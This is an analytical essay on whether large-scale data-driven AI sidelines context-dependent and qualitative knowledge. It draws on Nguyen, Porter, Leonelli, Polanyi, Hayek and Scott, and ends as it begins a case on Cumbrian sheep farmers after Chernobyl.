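# Does Large-Scale Data-Driven AI Marginalise Context-Dependent and Qualitative Knowledge?

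## The claim, its terms and its six premises

Data-driven artificial intelligence (AI) is software that learns its behaviour from large datasets instead of following rules written by hand, as older software did. It can classify tumours in medical images, predict how proteins fold, recommend products to shoppers and answer questions in ordinary language. Critics, most of them social scientists, philosophers and humanities scholars, object that it favours what people can count and standardise, and pushes aside knowledge that depends on place, practice, experience or interpretation. For example, a nurse who has visited the same household for years knows things about it that the medical record has no field for. The critics fear that such knowledge will count for less as hospitals, laboratories and ministries come to rely on AI.

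The objection bundles together claims about data, about computers and about institutions, and some of them have much better support than others.

### How the systems learn

Most data-driven AI learns by correction. Developers choose a dataset and a general-purpose program with many adjustable settings. The program predicts the answer for each recorded example, and a training procedure compares the prediction with the recorded answer and adjusts the settings slightly to reduce the error. Developers don't have to specify which features matter, but the program can learn only from what was recorded. A circumstance that nobody recorded, and that left no trace in the data, cannot influence the result.

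AI includes more than data-driven systems. *Types of AI and their use in science* (International Science Council, 2025) describes it as a constellation of paradigms, each with its own approach to learning or inference. The critics' case does not apply equally to all of them. For example, a program that applies a tax code rule by rule may have serious faults, but not the ones the critics describe. *Artificial intelligence and illusions of understanding in scientific research* (Messeri and Crockett, 2024) reports a common division of data-driven AI into predictive tools, which use patterns in existing data to make predictions about new data, and generative tools, which use such patterns to produce new data and text.

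The generative tool most relevant here is the language model, an AI system that learns from large amounts of text to predict and produce text. *From Tokens To Agents* (Barolo, 2026) explains the steps for researchers without a technical background. Developers gather text, mostly from the public web, and a program splits it into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. One openly documented collection, Dolma, holds three trillion tokens, 85.3 per cent of them from Common Crawl, a non-profit archive of web pages. The model represents each token as a vector, a long list of numbers, and tokens that appear in similar contexts in the training text end up with similar vectors. Older systems gave each word a single vector, so "bank" had the same vector whether it meant the side of a river or a lender. A modern language model updates the vector using the rest of the sentence, so the two meanings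 get different vectors.

This changed the debate, because interview transcripts, field notes and case histories are text. An analyst in 2010 usually had to reduce them to categories or counts before a program could do much with them, whereas a language model can process them as written. But the context that distinguishes the two senses of "bank" consists of neighbouring words. The critics usually use "context" to mean who was speaking, to whom, under what circumstances, and what everyone present already knew. The earlier critics never had to consider whether skill with neighbouring words gives a model any understanding of those circumstances.

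### The "end of theory" and the replies to it

Their target was Chris Anderson's *The End of Theory* (2008), an essay in the technology magazine Wired, which he then edited. Anderson argued that scientists had always relied on simplified models of the world, all of them wrong to some degree. He claimed that companies now held so much data that statistical programs could find patterns without a hypothesis to guide the search, and that for practical purposes a correlation was enough. His examples included Google, which ranked web pages by the statistics of incoming links without knowing, or needing to know, why one page was better than another. Another was the biologist J. Craig Venter, who discovered thousands of previously unknown species of bacteria and other organisms by sequencing DNA from the ocean and the air. The new approach, Anderson wrote, forces people to "view data mathematically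 first and establish a context for it later".

Few people have held this view in its pure form, and possibly not even Anderson did. He attributed to Peter Norvig, then Google's research director, the remark that one can increasingly succeed without models. In *All we want are the facts, ma'am*, Norvig answered that he had never said this and disagreed with it. He reported that Anderson told him later that summer, "I was going for a reaction." Norvig also showed that predictions from data rest on theoretical assumptions. Someone who flips a coin 1,000 times and gets 513 heads may predict heads 51.3 per cent of the time, but only by assuming that the future will resemble the past and that the price of gold has no effect on the coin. So Anderson is easy to refute, but refuting him does little to undermine data-driven AI as its builders understand it.

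*Critical Questions for Big Data*, by danah boyd and Kate Crawford (2012), was the reply that set the terms for later critics. They thought "big data" a poor name, since all the Twitter messages on a topic may take up less space than a census that nobody had called big data. They cared less about size than about the capacity to search, pool and cross-reference large datasets. Their definition has three parts: the technology that does this, the practice of looking for patterns in the results to support economic, social, technical or legal claims, and a mythology, the widespread belief that large datasets give access to a higher form of knowledge with an aura of objectivity. Because the definition includes a belief, some of their criticisms would still apply even if every program worked perfectly.

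Two of the paper's six "provocations" bear directly on context and qualitative knowledge. On objectivity, boyd and Crawford point out that researchers must clean social media data before analysing it, and that deciding what to count and what to ignore is interpretation, however large the dataset. A larger dataset can even make the results less reliable, because a big enough search will turn up patterns by accident. They cite an analyst who found a strong but meaningless correlation between the S&P 500 share index and butter production in Bangladesh.

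On context, boyd and Crawford argue that analysts cut data down to fit a mathematical model and may lose its meaning in the process. Sociologists and anthropologists used to work out people's relationships from interviews, surveys and observation. Researchers with access to platform data can instead draw a network from contact lists, or from records of who messages whom, and are tempted to treat it as equivalent. But people follow friends, colleagues, celebrities and interesting strangers for many different reasons, so a follower list is not a map of their relationships. Their provocation about access is that only the companies that run the platforms see the full data, and that the value placed on computational skill creates a new ranking among scholars according to who can read the numbers. They support these arguments with well-chosen examples, mostly from research on social media. The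 examples show that the errors are easy to make, but boyd and Crawford did not try to measure how often researchers make them.

The geographer Rob Kitchin took a middle position in 2014. He rejected the idea that data can do without theory, but he saw more promise in what he called data-driven science, in which researchers draw hypotheses from patterns in the data and then test them in the usual way. For the social sciences and humanities he proposed a "situated" epistemology, or account of knowledge, in which researchers keep the statistics and simulations but state their own standpoint, how the data were produced, who funded the work and what the method cannot capture. They would also carry out small, close studies alongside the large ones. On this proposal, contextual knowledge has a place in data-heavy research if researchers make the effort to include it.

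Later developments give some support to both sides. Noble (2026) reports that AI now matches or in some cases exceeds human pattern recognition in a number of data-driven sciences, and describes the 2024 Nobel Prizes in physics and chemistry, which recognised work on neural networks, protein design and protein folding prediction, as a coming of age. Beltoft and Galke (2025), in *Not Everything That Counts Can Be Counted*, extend the old complaint to the new tools. They argue that developers have built sophisticated systems for quantitative science, up to fully automated discovery pipelines, while researchers who work with interviews and observation make do with general-purpose chatbots not designed for their work. These reports are compatible, because protein folding is a problem where measurements from different laboratories can be combined, and success there is little evidence of how well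 AI handles interviews.

### Numbers, descriptions and context

People who make this complaint often treat two distinctions as one. The first is between quantitative knowledge, expressed in measurements and counts, and qualitative knowledge, expressed in descriptions, interpretations, narratives or cases. The second is between context-dependent and context-free knowledge. The meaning or truth of context-dependent knowledge depends on the situation it came from, so it may mislead elsewhere, while context-free knowledge can pass between strangers without much harm. Combining the two distinctions gives four categories. The examples come from Anderson, boyd and Crawford, and Sabina Leonelli's entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *Scientific Research and Big Data* (2020).

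| | Travels well without its context | Misleads without its context |
|---|---|---|
| Quantitative | The circumference of a cell, as a biologist measures it in the laboratory | Hours of contact in phone records, as a measure of how close two people are |
| Qualitative | A DNA sequence as the sign of a new species | A close study of how one vault inspector finds and uses information at work |

The phone records are as numerical as the cell, yet they can still mislead. Workers may spend more time with colleagues than with a husband or wife, but that doesn't mean the colleagues matter more to them. Venter's conclusion that a DNA sequence marks a new species is a classification, not a quantity, but anybody with the same database can check it, even though Venter could tell almost nothing about how the organism looked or lived. The researcher Veinot followed a single vault inspector at a hydroelectric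 utility and showed that "information practices", which scholars had mostly studied among office workers quick to adopt new technology, exist well outside offices. That lesson applies beyond the one case, but the inspector's own routines would be a poor guide to anyone else's.

Leonelli contrasts two views of data. On the representational view, data have a fixed content that good methods uncover. On the relational view, something counts as data only when people treat it as potential evidence for a claim, and its meaning depends on where it came from and how they use it. For example, a tourist's photograph of a plant is a souvenir until a botanist studying the plants of that region takes an interest in it. Leonelli gives good reasons for the relational view, based on how scientists reuse one another's data. If that view is right, nothing is wholly context-free, including what is in the left-hand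 column, and the two columns mark the ends of a scale. People who publish data can move it along that scale by recording enough about its origin for others to put it back into context.

The distinction matters because a defence against one complaint may not work against the other. If a language model can competently summarise a thousand interviews, that is evidence against the claim that AI cannot use qualitative material, but it may not address the complaint that the summary loses what the interviews meant in the village where people gave them.

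### Marginalised or superseded

To marginalise a kind of knowledge is to give it less weight than it deserves. People can do this by leaving the knowledge out, distorting it, or discounting it even when they have it intact. Beltoft and Galke describe all three. Communities whose knowledge is oral or local publish little, so little of that knowledge reaches the text that language models learn from. Some researchers now use chatbots in place of interview participants, which replaces the contradictions of real people with averaged, fluent answers. They also argue that when most AI for science serves quantitative work, interpretive research starts to look less rigorous than it is. This kind of discounting can happen without any fault in the software, and better training data would not fix it.

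A better method can replace a body of knowledge without marginalising it. Norvig's example is the spelling corrector, which a programmer can build from data where it once took "the sweat and tears of linguists". The program assumes that small slips are more likely than large ones and that patterns of word use stay stable over time. It leaves out much of what linguists know about language, as Norvig admits, but it is good enough for correcting spelling. If linguists' handwritten rules do that job less well, dropping them does linguists no wrong. Their knowledge would be marginalised only if people concluded from the success of spelling correctors that linguistics has nothing to teach about language.

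Spelling correction is an easy example because everyone agrees on what a good spelling corrector does. In other cases, people disagree about the standard itself. Anderson's evidence that Google needed no knowledge of the culture of advertising was that it conquered the advertising market. That is a fair test of a business but a poor test of whether anyone understood advertising. Critics who allege marginalisation and defenders who claim that the old knowledge has simply lost therefore both have to name a task and a standard that do not already favour the machine.

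### The six premises

Stated in full, the critics' argument has six premises.

1. Using observations at scale requires a standard form, and the standard form drops context. The usual name for this is decontextualisation: removing the circumstances of an observation so that strangers can use, compare and add it up.
2. Some knowledge does not survive that form. The main candidates are tacit knowledge, which people show in skilled practice and cannot fully put into words; local knowledge of a particular place or community; and thick description, which gives the setting and meaning of an act along with the act.
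3. The lost knowledge would improve conclusions or decisions.
4. Language models do not remove the loss.
5. Science and policy give less weight to what is lost as they adopt AI.
6. The cost falls mainly on people and fields that already had little weight.

Opponents can dispute the argument at several points. They can accept that standard forms drop context but deny that this matters, since every useful summary leaves something out. The critics would then need to show cases in which the missing knowledge would have improved an answer. Opponents can also say that the complaint was fair in 2012 but no longer holds, because a language model that reads the nurse's notes doesn't need a field for everything the nurse knows. The critics reply that many things never reach the notes, and that how well a model understands the rest depends on its training data. Barolo warns that patterns common in the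 training text become common in the output, which makes the models less reliable for research on marginalised communities or the Global South.

Unlike the earlier premises, the premise about science and policy concerns a change over time in what institutions do. Even if all the earlier premises were true, a ministry could adopt AI and spend the savings on fieldwork, so evidence for this premise has to come from how researchers, funders and officials behave. The Royal Society wrote in its 2024 report *Science in the Age of AI* that changing incentives "may be increasing pressure on researchers" to adopt advanced AI at the expense of more conventional methods. The wording is cautious, and conventional methods include ordinary statistics and laboratory work, so this is at most a hint that qualitative research is losing ground.

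Even if the last premise were false and the loss of knowledge fell evenly on rich and poor, on physicists and ethnographers, conclusions and decisions would still suffer. The premise adds a charge of injustice, which needs separate evidence about whose knowledge is lost.

### A strong and a moderate version

The critics disagree about where the loss comes from. On the strong version, it comes from the method itself, because any dataset that strangers can pool has to shed context, no matter who collects it or how carefully. The philosopher C. Thi Nguyen comes close to this in *The Limits of Data*, an essay for Issues in Science and Technology, where he writes that the limits are "built into the core of what data is", though he also ties them to the way real institutions collect data. On the moderate version, the loss comes from what institutions choose to build, buy, fund and reward. Beltoft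 and Galke say that the current situation reflects design limitations and nothing inherent in AI.

Stephen Downes, who writes on learning and technology, has argued against Nguyen that the trade-off between portability and context holds only for data aggregated from many people in many settings, and that data about one person in one setting keeps its nuance. Downes is right about data in general, so the strong version of the claim should not cover all data. His objection is weaker against large-scale AI, which learns from such aggregated data. It would be stronger if a system trained on that data could then work from a detailed record of a single case, which is how people often use language models.

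The versions also differ in what would refute them. A defender of the strong version has to explain away every system that keeps the relevant context, so a single convincing counterexample would seriously weaken it. Beltoft and Galke list some early attempts at such systems. One tool, Cody, proposes labels for passages in interviews and records the source of each suggestion, so the researcher can check it before accepting it. Most such tools are prototypes or add-ons to existing software, and most work only on English-language material. They weaken the strong version without overturning it, since help with a first pass at labelling falls far short of interpretation.

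The moderate version could be true however many good tools exist. It is false if institutions that adopt AI give contextual and qualitative knowledge as much weight as before, and its defenders need evidence of a pattern across institutions, not just a few striking failures. The remedies also depend on what causes the loss. If the method itself causes it, people who want to keep contextual knowledge in a decision must give it a route that bypasses the dataset, such as a hearing, a site visit or a professional with the authority to overrule the score. If institutional choices cause it, then better tools, fuller records of where data came from and different rewards for researchers could reduce it.

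## What is lost when observations become data

C. Thi Nguyen, writing in Issues in Science and Technology, makes the fullest argument for the first premise, that observations need a standard form and that the form drops context. He starts from the definition of information given by Theodore Porter, a historian of quantification, as "communication with people who are unknown to one another" and who therefore have no personal basis for understanding each other. Much everyday conversation falls outside this definition. A remark between two colleagues can depend on years of shared work, and a stranger who overhears it may learn nothing.

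Nguyen argues that because many people collect data and other people add it up, the collectors must use the same categories and follow a procedure that any of them can repeat with about the same result. Such a procedure can't rely on knowledge that only some collectors have, or on an understanding between one collector and one person, so whoever designs it takes those things out. Nguyen thinks data can't be moved and combined without this loss, and that the loss grows as the users become more varied. A fairer sample would not reduce it, because it happens in every row, whoever the row describes.

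His simplest example is his own grading. He gives each student essay paragraphs of comments and a letter grade. In the comments he can judge a paper by what it attempts, so he discusses originality in one and accuracy about Aristotle in another. He can concentrate on the prose of a student who wants to be a journalist, and he can allude to conversations from class. A registrar can only file these comments, but can average the letter grade with those from every other department, and an employer will understand the result. But two essays with a B may have opposite faults, and nobody can tell from the grade what those faults were.

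Land measurement shows the same exchange on a larger scale. Nguyen takes the example from Porter's *Trust in Numbers*, which drew it from the Polish historian Witold Kula. A "hide" was the amount of land needed to keep an average family, so a hide of poor soil covered more ground than a hide of good soil. To assess one, a person had to know the soil, the fish in the rivers, the deer in the woods and how a drought would affect them all. An official in a distant capital could not check such a judgement. Any surveyor can measure an acre, but an official who knows only the acreage can't tell how many people the land will feed. According to Nguyen, societies tend to replace hides with acres when they move from local government to large central bureaucracies.

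The older measures could also serve the powerful, though. Porter (2015), in *Quantification in the History of the Social Sciences*, describes how a town might fix its official bushel to the town hall and people would still argue over how to fill it. The vessel could be tall or wide, the seller could pour the wheat from a height to pack it down, and complicated customs governed whether to heap it. People often haggled over the measure instead of the price. James C. Scott's *Seeing Like a State*, which draws on the same historian as Porter, argues that power relations marked every act of measurement. Porter notes that French petitioners asked for fixed measures to protect them from their lords' discretion. Part of the context that the metric system removed was the lord's freedom to decide how full a bushel had to be.

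Nguyen's other filter is classification. Officials worldwide use the International Classification of Diseases to code causes of death. Geoffrey Bowker and Susan Leigh Star, who wrote a history of classification systems, found that it had separate categories for falls from playground equipment, chairs, wheelchairs, beds and commodes. For falls in the natural world, it had one category for cliffs and another for everything else, including embankments, haystacks and trees. A researcher can count deaths from wheelchair falls across many countries but cannot tell whether someone fell from a haystack or a tree, because that detail was lost when a clerk chose the code.

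This example supports the moderate version of the critics' claim better than the strong one. Nothing about data prevented a separate category for haystacks. Bowker and Star attribute the uneven detail to the system's designers, who cared more about urban and industrial accidents. Nguyen adds that adding a new cause of death is also difficult in practice, because hundreds of national offices must change their forms. Any finite list will have an "other" category somewhere, but people choose what goes into it.

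### Why institutions accept the loss

Institutions accept the loss partly because they want what the historians Lorraine Daston and Peter Galison called mechanical objectivity. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Scientific Objectivity*, Daston and Galison used the phrase for the ideal of replacing a scientific illustrator's judgement with a fixed routine. Nguyen uses it more broadly, for any procedure that people with a given training can repeat with about the same results.

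A measure can be repeatable without being accurate. The police can charge a driver whose blood alcohol reaches 0.08 per cent, although some people are impaired below that level and others are not impaired above it. The law is meant to prevent impaired driving, but it uses a number because two officers will agree on a breathalyser reading and may disagree when judging impairment by eye. Countries set a voting age for the same reason, since they can check a birth date but have no repeatable test for maturity.

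Porter gives a political explanation for the spread of such procedures. He studied British actuaries, French state engineers and the US Army Corps of Engineers, and concluded that officials turn to calculation when they are too weak to defend their own judgement. From the 1930s the Corps had to justify federal water projects to Congress and hostile litigants by comparing costs and benefits in money. The engineers struggled to price life, health, recreation and scenery, and Porter writes that whatever they did not quantify "tended to disappear". In *The Greatest Number*, an interview with Adam Florin for the magazine Triple Canopy, he said that such professionals would have used their expertise flexibly if sceptical outsiders had not been watching them.

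If the same experts would have kept more context under less suspicion, then much of the loss came from their relations with Congress and the courts rather than from measurement itself, which is a problem for the strong version. Porter also sees the case for impersonal rules. He warned Florin against idealising a welfare system in which a few officials decide who is needy. Those officials may respond to the suffering of people near them, which is especially bad for applicants whom others regard as different. People who want to restore contextual judgement therefore need to specify who would exercise it.

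### What Nguyen's 2026 book adds

Nguyen, in *Objectivity Laundering*, an excerpt from his book *The Score* (2026), extends the argument to value judgements hidden inside measurements. In 1948 the US National Park Service priced a day's visit to a park at 12.5 cents so that it could include recreation in a cost-benefit analysis. Nobody could have measured that figure, but after careful accounting the total looked like a finding. In other cases people measure one thing accurately and let it stand for another, as when they treat weight as health.

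Nguyen's most interesting case is wine, because what the scores leave out eventually disappears from the wines too. Professional tasters score wine without food, since a wine that is superb with roast chicken may be dull with a peppery steak. High scores sell wine, so many makers now produce big, fruity wines that score well but interact little with food. Nguyen gives no figures for how far this has gone. If he is right, a drinker who grew up with these wines might never learn how wine and food can affect each other.

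The narrowing matters more for the first premise. Nguyen now says that large-scale data works best for qualities that stay stable between contexts, can be counted mechanically and involve no value decision. It tends to fail for qualities that vary with context, take skill to recognise or depend on what someone values. He gives antibiotics as an example of success, because they work on most human bodies and a laboratory can check mechanically whether the bacteria have gone. He also says that people can measure inches, pounds and calories without losing information.

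In an interview with Yascha Mounk, *C. Thi Nguyen on Why Measuring Everything Ruins Everything*, Nguyen said he was asking which measures come to dominate the attention of large institutions, not whether some part of life is unquantifiable in principle. He gave body mass index as an example of a measure that can be good or bad depending on its use. A sudden five-point jump across a nation would be a useful alarm, but the index is a terrible goal for one person's health. This position is easier to defend than the claim that data always loses what matters.

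### What more data can fix

People who build predictive systems naturally suggest collecting more data. Whether that helps depends on whether they collect more cases or record more about each case.

A hypothetical hospital trains a program to predict which patients it will have to admit. Some patients' records show three missed appointments but not the reason. Half of these patients are still ill but have no transport to the clinic, and their risk of admission is 0.5. The other half stopped coming because they recovered, and their risk is 0.1. The best prediction from the record alone is the average, 0.3, for all of them, which is too low for the patients without transport and too high for those who recovered.

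Statisticians measure the resulting error with the variance, the average squared distance between an outcome and its mean. For an event that happens with probability p, the variance is p × (1 − p).

| Patients with three missed appointments | Share | Risk of admission | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lack transport | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| Have recovered | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.09 |
| All, with the reason unknown | 1 | 0.3 | 0.21 |

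Let Y be the outcome (1 for admission, 0 for none), X the recorded facts and C the unrecorded context, here the reason for the missed appointments. The law of total variance splits the error into two parts:

Var(Y|X) = E[Var(Y|X,C)|X] + Var(E[Y|X,C]|X)

The left side, 0.21, is the average squared error of the best prediction anyone can make from the record. The first term on the right, 0.17, is the average squared error that would remain for someone who also knew the reason. It is half of 0.25 plus half of 0.09. The last term, 0.04, is the error due to not knowing the reason. It is 0.2 squared, because each group's true risk is 0.2 away from the average of 0.3.

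More cases help the program estimate the average. If it has data on n earlier patients with three missed appointments, uncertainty about their average adds 0.21/n to the expected squared error. The total is 0.2121 with 100 patients and about 0.21002 with 10,000. It cannot fall below an error floor of 0.21, however many more cases of the same kind the hospital collects. Recording the reason for each missed appointment lowers the floor to 0.17. The remaining error comes from chance and whatever else the hospital has not recorded.

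A hospital that sent a car to every patient with a risk above 0.4 would send none using the first model and one to every stranded patient using the second, even though the improvement of 0.04 is less than a fifth of the total.

Instead of asking patients directly, the hospital may be able to use a proxy, a measurable stand-in such as whether they still collect prescriptions. Suppose the proxy puts patients in the right group four times out of five. The patients it marks as stranded then have an average risk of 0.42 and the others 0.18, and the proxy removes 0.0144 of the 0.04, a little over a third. This is a good argument for large datasets with many columns, since they can recover some context that nobody set out to record.

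Extra columns spread the data more thinly. Twenty yes-or-no facts about a patient allow more than a million combinations, so most combinations will have few patients or none. Data scientists call the general problem the curse of dimensionality. As Leonelli explains in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the more variables a classification uses, the more data it needs before its results will generalise. Programs deal with this by assuming that similar combinations behave alike. The assumption usually helps, but it is least reliable for unusual patients, whose circumstances the hospital would most need to know.

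The equation also measures only the losses that affect Y. Nguyen once asked a group of machine-learning researchers how they had defined "good art" for a system meant to produce it. They had used hours of viewing on Netflix. When he objected that engagement might reflect addictiveness more than quality, they answered that they would happily use a better measure if he could show them a large dataset of one. More variables about viewers and films would help such a system predict viewing hours, but they would not narrow the gap between viewing hours and good art, because that gap comes from the choice of Y.

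### Putting context back

On Sabina Leonelli's relational view, the meaning of data depends on their origin and use, which suggests that the loss need not be permanent. In *What Counts as Scientific Data*, Leonelli (2015), like Nguyen, treats portability as essential to data, but allows data to take almost any form. The data for a claim that mice with a certain genetic make-up behave abnormally may include videos, blood samples, genome sequences and an observer's notes. A video is portable without being reduced to a grade, Nguyen's best-known example, so portability does not always require such extreme compression.

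In *The challenges of big data biology*, Leonelli (2019) argues that researchers are rightly reluctant to trust data whose history is undocumented. Curators can record how, where and from what organism a laboratory produced each result, and link the entry to the original tissue or specimen so that a later team can repeat the work. The hospital's equivalent would be to keep patients' phone numbers, with permission to call and ask why they had stopped coming.

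Such detailed description considerably weakens the strong version, but it takes a lot of work, and Leonelli accepts that it may slow research down. Her earlier paper, *What Difference Does Quantity Make* (Leonelli, 2014), took its examples from databases on a few much-studied organisms, such as the fruit fly and the small plant Arabidopsis. These were among the best-funded projects in biology, and she wrote that the vast majority of data in the life sciences lacked adequate curation.

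The records of origin also need standard labels, and biologists have argued at length over how a shared vocabulary should define words like "pathogen" and "metabolism". They can settle enough of these arguments to work together because they have similar training. Nguyen accepts that data made by and for specialists in forensic medicine can rely on their shared technical background, though not on knowledge of a particular community. So Leonelli's remedy works best where users already share a background, and would do less for a ministry that pools reports from thousands of villages.

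Even a full record helps only if someone uses it. The database in which Nguyen enters his grades has a box for notes, and he finds that little of what teachers write there reaches high-level decision-makers, because the system can add up grades but not notes. By contrast, Nguyen described to Mounk how admissions committees use the stock phrases in recommendation letters for a quick first sorting, then read the letters themselves when they have to choose. Because the letters contain both standard phrases and context, readers can decide when to rely on each.

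Downes's main objection is that the trade-off applies only to data aggregated across people and settings. He also proposes that researchers drop fixed categories, collect every type of data and look for patterns in it. That might have kept the haystacks in the data if clerks had written a sentence about each fall and a program had grouped the sentences, but it would not recover anything the clerks left out. His main objection has a limit too. A nurse who follows one patient may learn something that the aggregated record lacks, such as that he has no car, but to know that this puts his risk at 0.5 she needs to know what happened to many other patients without transport.

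### When abstraction does no harm

Dropping context does no harm when the context has no bearing on the question, and this defeats the strong version of the claim. In the hospital example, if stranded and recovered patients both had a risk of 0.3, the last term of the equation would be zero and the program would do just as well without a record of the reason. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on objectivity gives the example of a day in Durham, in the north of England, which may feel really hot to a local and very cold to a Mexican visitor, though both will accept that it was 21°C. A forecaster who pools readings from thousands of weather stations does not need to know how anyone felt.

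The strong version is right that any dataset strangers can pool leaves something out, but for many questions the missing part doesn't matter, as Nguyen concedes in the remark about inches and calories. A suitable standard is whether the data are good enough for a particular use, as *Data models, representation and adequacy-for-purpose* argues. The paper rejects both the idea that data simply mirror the world and the opposite idea that data are abstract structures that researchers can relate only to other abstract structures.

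The objection is a weaker defence of data-driven AI than it seems, because nobody can tell from a dataset whether its omissions are harmless. Suppose that, at each of two hospitals, the patients who missed three appointments fall into two equal groups that the records don't distinguish. At one hospital the groups' risks of admission are 0.5 and 0.1, and at the other both are 0.3. Both hospitals' records would show about 30 admissions for every 100 of these patients, and a program trained on either set would make the same prediction with the same error. To tell the hospitals apart, someone has to ask about what the records leave out. About 200 phone calls would be enough to reveal a gap as wide as 0.4, but the hospital has to suspect that there is something to ask about.

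How much the loss matters also depends on the question. Grouping falls from haystacks with falls from trees makes no difference to a national total of deaths from falls, but it hides information that someone planning a farm safety campaign needs. Much of the value of large datasets comes from uses that nobody foresaw when the data were collected. A clerk filling in a form can't know which omitted details will matter to a program trained on those forms twenty years later.

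## Kinds of knowledge that are hard to record

The critics' second premise is about knowledge that is harder to record than a detail a clerk leaves off a form, which the clerk could usually have written down. They support it with ideas from several disciplines, including tacit knowledge, local know-how and thick description, which they often treat as interchangeable. Asking why the knowledge is missing from a dataset makes these ideas easier to tell apart. There are four common reasons, each with a different remedy.

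| Why the knowledge is missing | Example | What could help |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody recorded it | Which pasture is short of grass this week | Ask people, or let those on the spot decide |
| The standard form distorts it | A wink, entered as an eyelid movement | A fuller form, such as a written account |
| Its holders cannot articulate it | How to balance on a bicycle | Examples to imitate, or a skilled person in the room |
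| Its holders choose not to share it | Private doubts about a neighbour's employer | Trust and consent, or accepting the refusal |

### Skills that people cannot put into words

The chemist and philosopher Michael Polanyi gave the best-known account of knowledge that its holders can't articulate. In *Tacit Knowing*, Polanyi (1962) wrote that a cyclist knows how to stay upright without being able to say how, and may even have a mistaken theory about it. He explained this by distinguishing two kinds of awareness. The cyclist attends to the ride while relying on many small muscular movements, which he knows only through what they contribute to it. Attending to the movements directly spoils the performance, just as a batsman who looks at the bat misses the ball.

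People do teach cycling, but Polanyi argued that the instructions always leave a gap, and that pupils must discover by their own effort what the teacher could not tell them.

He thought recognition worked the same way. Medical students can read about symptoms, but they have to learn diagnosis at the bedside. Almost any description of a face fits millions of people. The British police kept a file of 550 facial features from which a witness could assemble a likeness, but even that likeness was only one clue among others. The atomic spy Claus Fuchs hesitated when investigators showed him photographs of a suspected accomplice, and recognised the man only from a film of him walking about.

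Polanyi went on to claim that all knowledge is ultimately tacit, because nobody can use a statement without understanding it, and understanding is tacit. If he was right, a rainfall table and an anthropologist's field report both depend on readers who know more than the page contains. The claim is plausible, but it gives no reason to think that AI loses more tacit knowledge than a library does.

In *Tacit and Explicit Knowledge*, the sociologist Harry Collins (2010) distinguishes three kinds of tacit knowledge. Relational tacit knowledge is knowledge that people could describe if they made the effort. Somatic tacit knowledge consists of bodily abilities such as balance. Collective tacit knowledge belongs to a society, like the rules of a language, and people pick it up by living in that society. A cyclist in traffic needs somatic knowledge to stay upright and collective knowledge to understand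 what drivers expect.

In *Analysing Tacit Knowledge*, Collins calls relational tacit knowledge the key to distinguishing the three kinds. It also bears on the critics' premise, because a patient interviewer could get much of it into words. Commoncog, a website about expertise, notes in its summary of Collins that such knowledge sometimes stays unspoken because people do not want to explain what they know.

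### Local facts and practical know-how

The economist Friedrich Hayek was interested in knowledge that its holders could easily state. In *The Use of Knowledge in Society* (1945), he argued against central planning and contrasted scientific knowledge with knowledge of "the particular circumstances of time and place". For example, one person knows that a machine is idle, and another knows that a cargo ship will sail half-empty. Such facts are scattered among many people and soon go out of date. Hayek thought society could use them only by leaving decisions to the people who held them or by securing their active cooperation.

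Hayek also wrote that this knowledge "by its nature cannot enter into statistics", because statisticians lump together things that differ in location or quality. That fairly described the figures available to a planner in 1945. A delivery company can now track each van minute by minute without averaging them, so technology has weakened this part of his argument wherever a sensor can record the relevant fact. Technology has done less to record another item on his list, "knowledge of people".

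Hayek accepted that knowledge could be usefully compressed into prices. When tin becomes scarce, its price rises and users economise, without knowing whether a mine has closed or somebody has found a new use for the metal. The price carries almost no context, but it works because each user combines it with detailed knowledge of their own business and decides what to do. Data-driven systems often instead send data from local people to a centre, which returns a score or recommendation. How much this difference matters depends on whether the people who receive the score are free to combine it with what they know.

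In *Seeing Like a State*, the political scientist James C. Scott used the Greek word metis for practical know-how. His definition, as quoted by the Schumacher Center for a New Economics, covers the practical skills and acquired intelligence that people use to respond to changing natural and human surroundings. People build up metis over years, whereas knowing that a ship is half-empty, as in Hayek's example, may be useless a day later. Part of metis may also be tacit in Polanyi's sense.

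One of Scott's examples comes from a study of two East German factories before 1989, which had to meet production quotas with old machines and too few spare parts. Each relied on an employee who could improvise repairs and another who drove around the country trading soap powder, wine and fashionable clothes for parts. Neither job appeared on the official organisation chart. Scott argues that the factories would have stopped if they had used only the official roles. A planner or program working only from the factories' official records would have missed what kept them running. Such trade was typically illegal in command economies, so the people who knew most about it had good reason to keep it out of the files.

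Scott accepts that a fixed routine may be adequate for a narrow task that never changes, and may be the most efficient choice in the short run. He also concedes that many of the social orders planners tried to replace were unjust. His case for know-how is strongest where conditions keep changing in ways the routine's designers did not foresee.

### Standpoint and meaning

Donna Haraway, a feminist theorist of science, argued in *Situated Knowledges* (1988) that all knowledge comes from a particular position. Critics of AI often cite her in defence of local knowledge, but her claim was broader. She called the illusion of "seeing everything from nowhere" the "god trick", and her examples of partial vision include spy satellites and the compound eyes of insects. By this account a dataset is situated too, since somebody collected it with particular instruments for a particular purpose, but its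 users tend to see no sign of that position.

Haraway, who was not a relativist, wanted accounts that were faithful to a real world, and she thought that very different communities could partly translate their knowledge for one another. She called it reductionism to make one language the compulsory standard for every translation. Her argument is therefore compatible with pooling data, but it is a reason to record who collected the data and why, as curators do in the biological databases Leonelli studied.

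Thick description concerns meaning more than standpoint. The term comes from the philosopher Gilbert Ryle, and the anthropologist Clifford Geertz made it famous in a 1973 essay. Ryle imagined two boys who each rapidly contract the right eyelid. One has a twitch, while the other is winking at a friend as part of a secret plan. A third boy mocks the wink by exaggerating it, and may first rehearse in front of a mirror. On film, their movements would look much the same. A thin description records the contracting eyelid, while a thick description includes the plan, the joke and the shared code that makes a wink possible. Geertz thought ethnographers should write about these.

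A thick description consists of words, so people can record it, unlike a sense of balance. It is lost when somebody codes a boy's wink as an eyelid movement, or when the observer doesn't know the boy well enough to recognise a wink. More space on the form would solve only the coding problem. It also wouldn't settle a disagreement between two well-informed observers, who may differ about whether the boy was mocking his friend. A language model can process either observer's written account, but it depends on the writer's report of what happened.

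### The Cumbrian sheep farmers

A well-documented case from the 1980s involved all four reasons. In early May 1986, thunderstorms washed radioactive caesium from the Chernobyl accident onto the uplands of Britain, including the Lake District in Cumbria. The government at first denied that there was any risk. It then found lamb containing 1,500 becquerels of caesium per kilogram, against a limit of 1,000, and on 20 June banned the movement and slaughter of sheep in the affected areas for three weeks. (A becquerel is one radioactive decay per second.)

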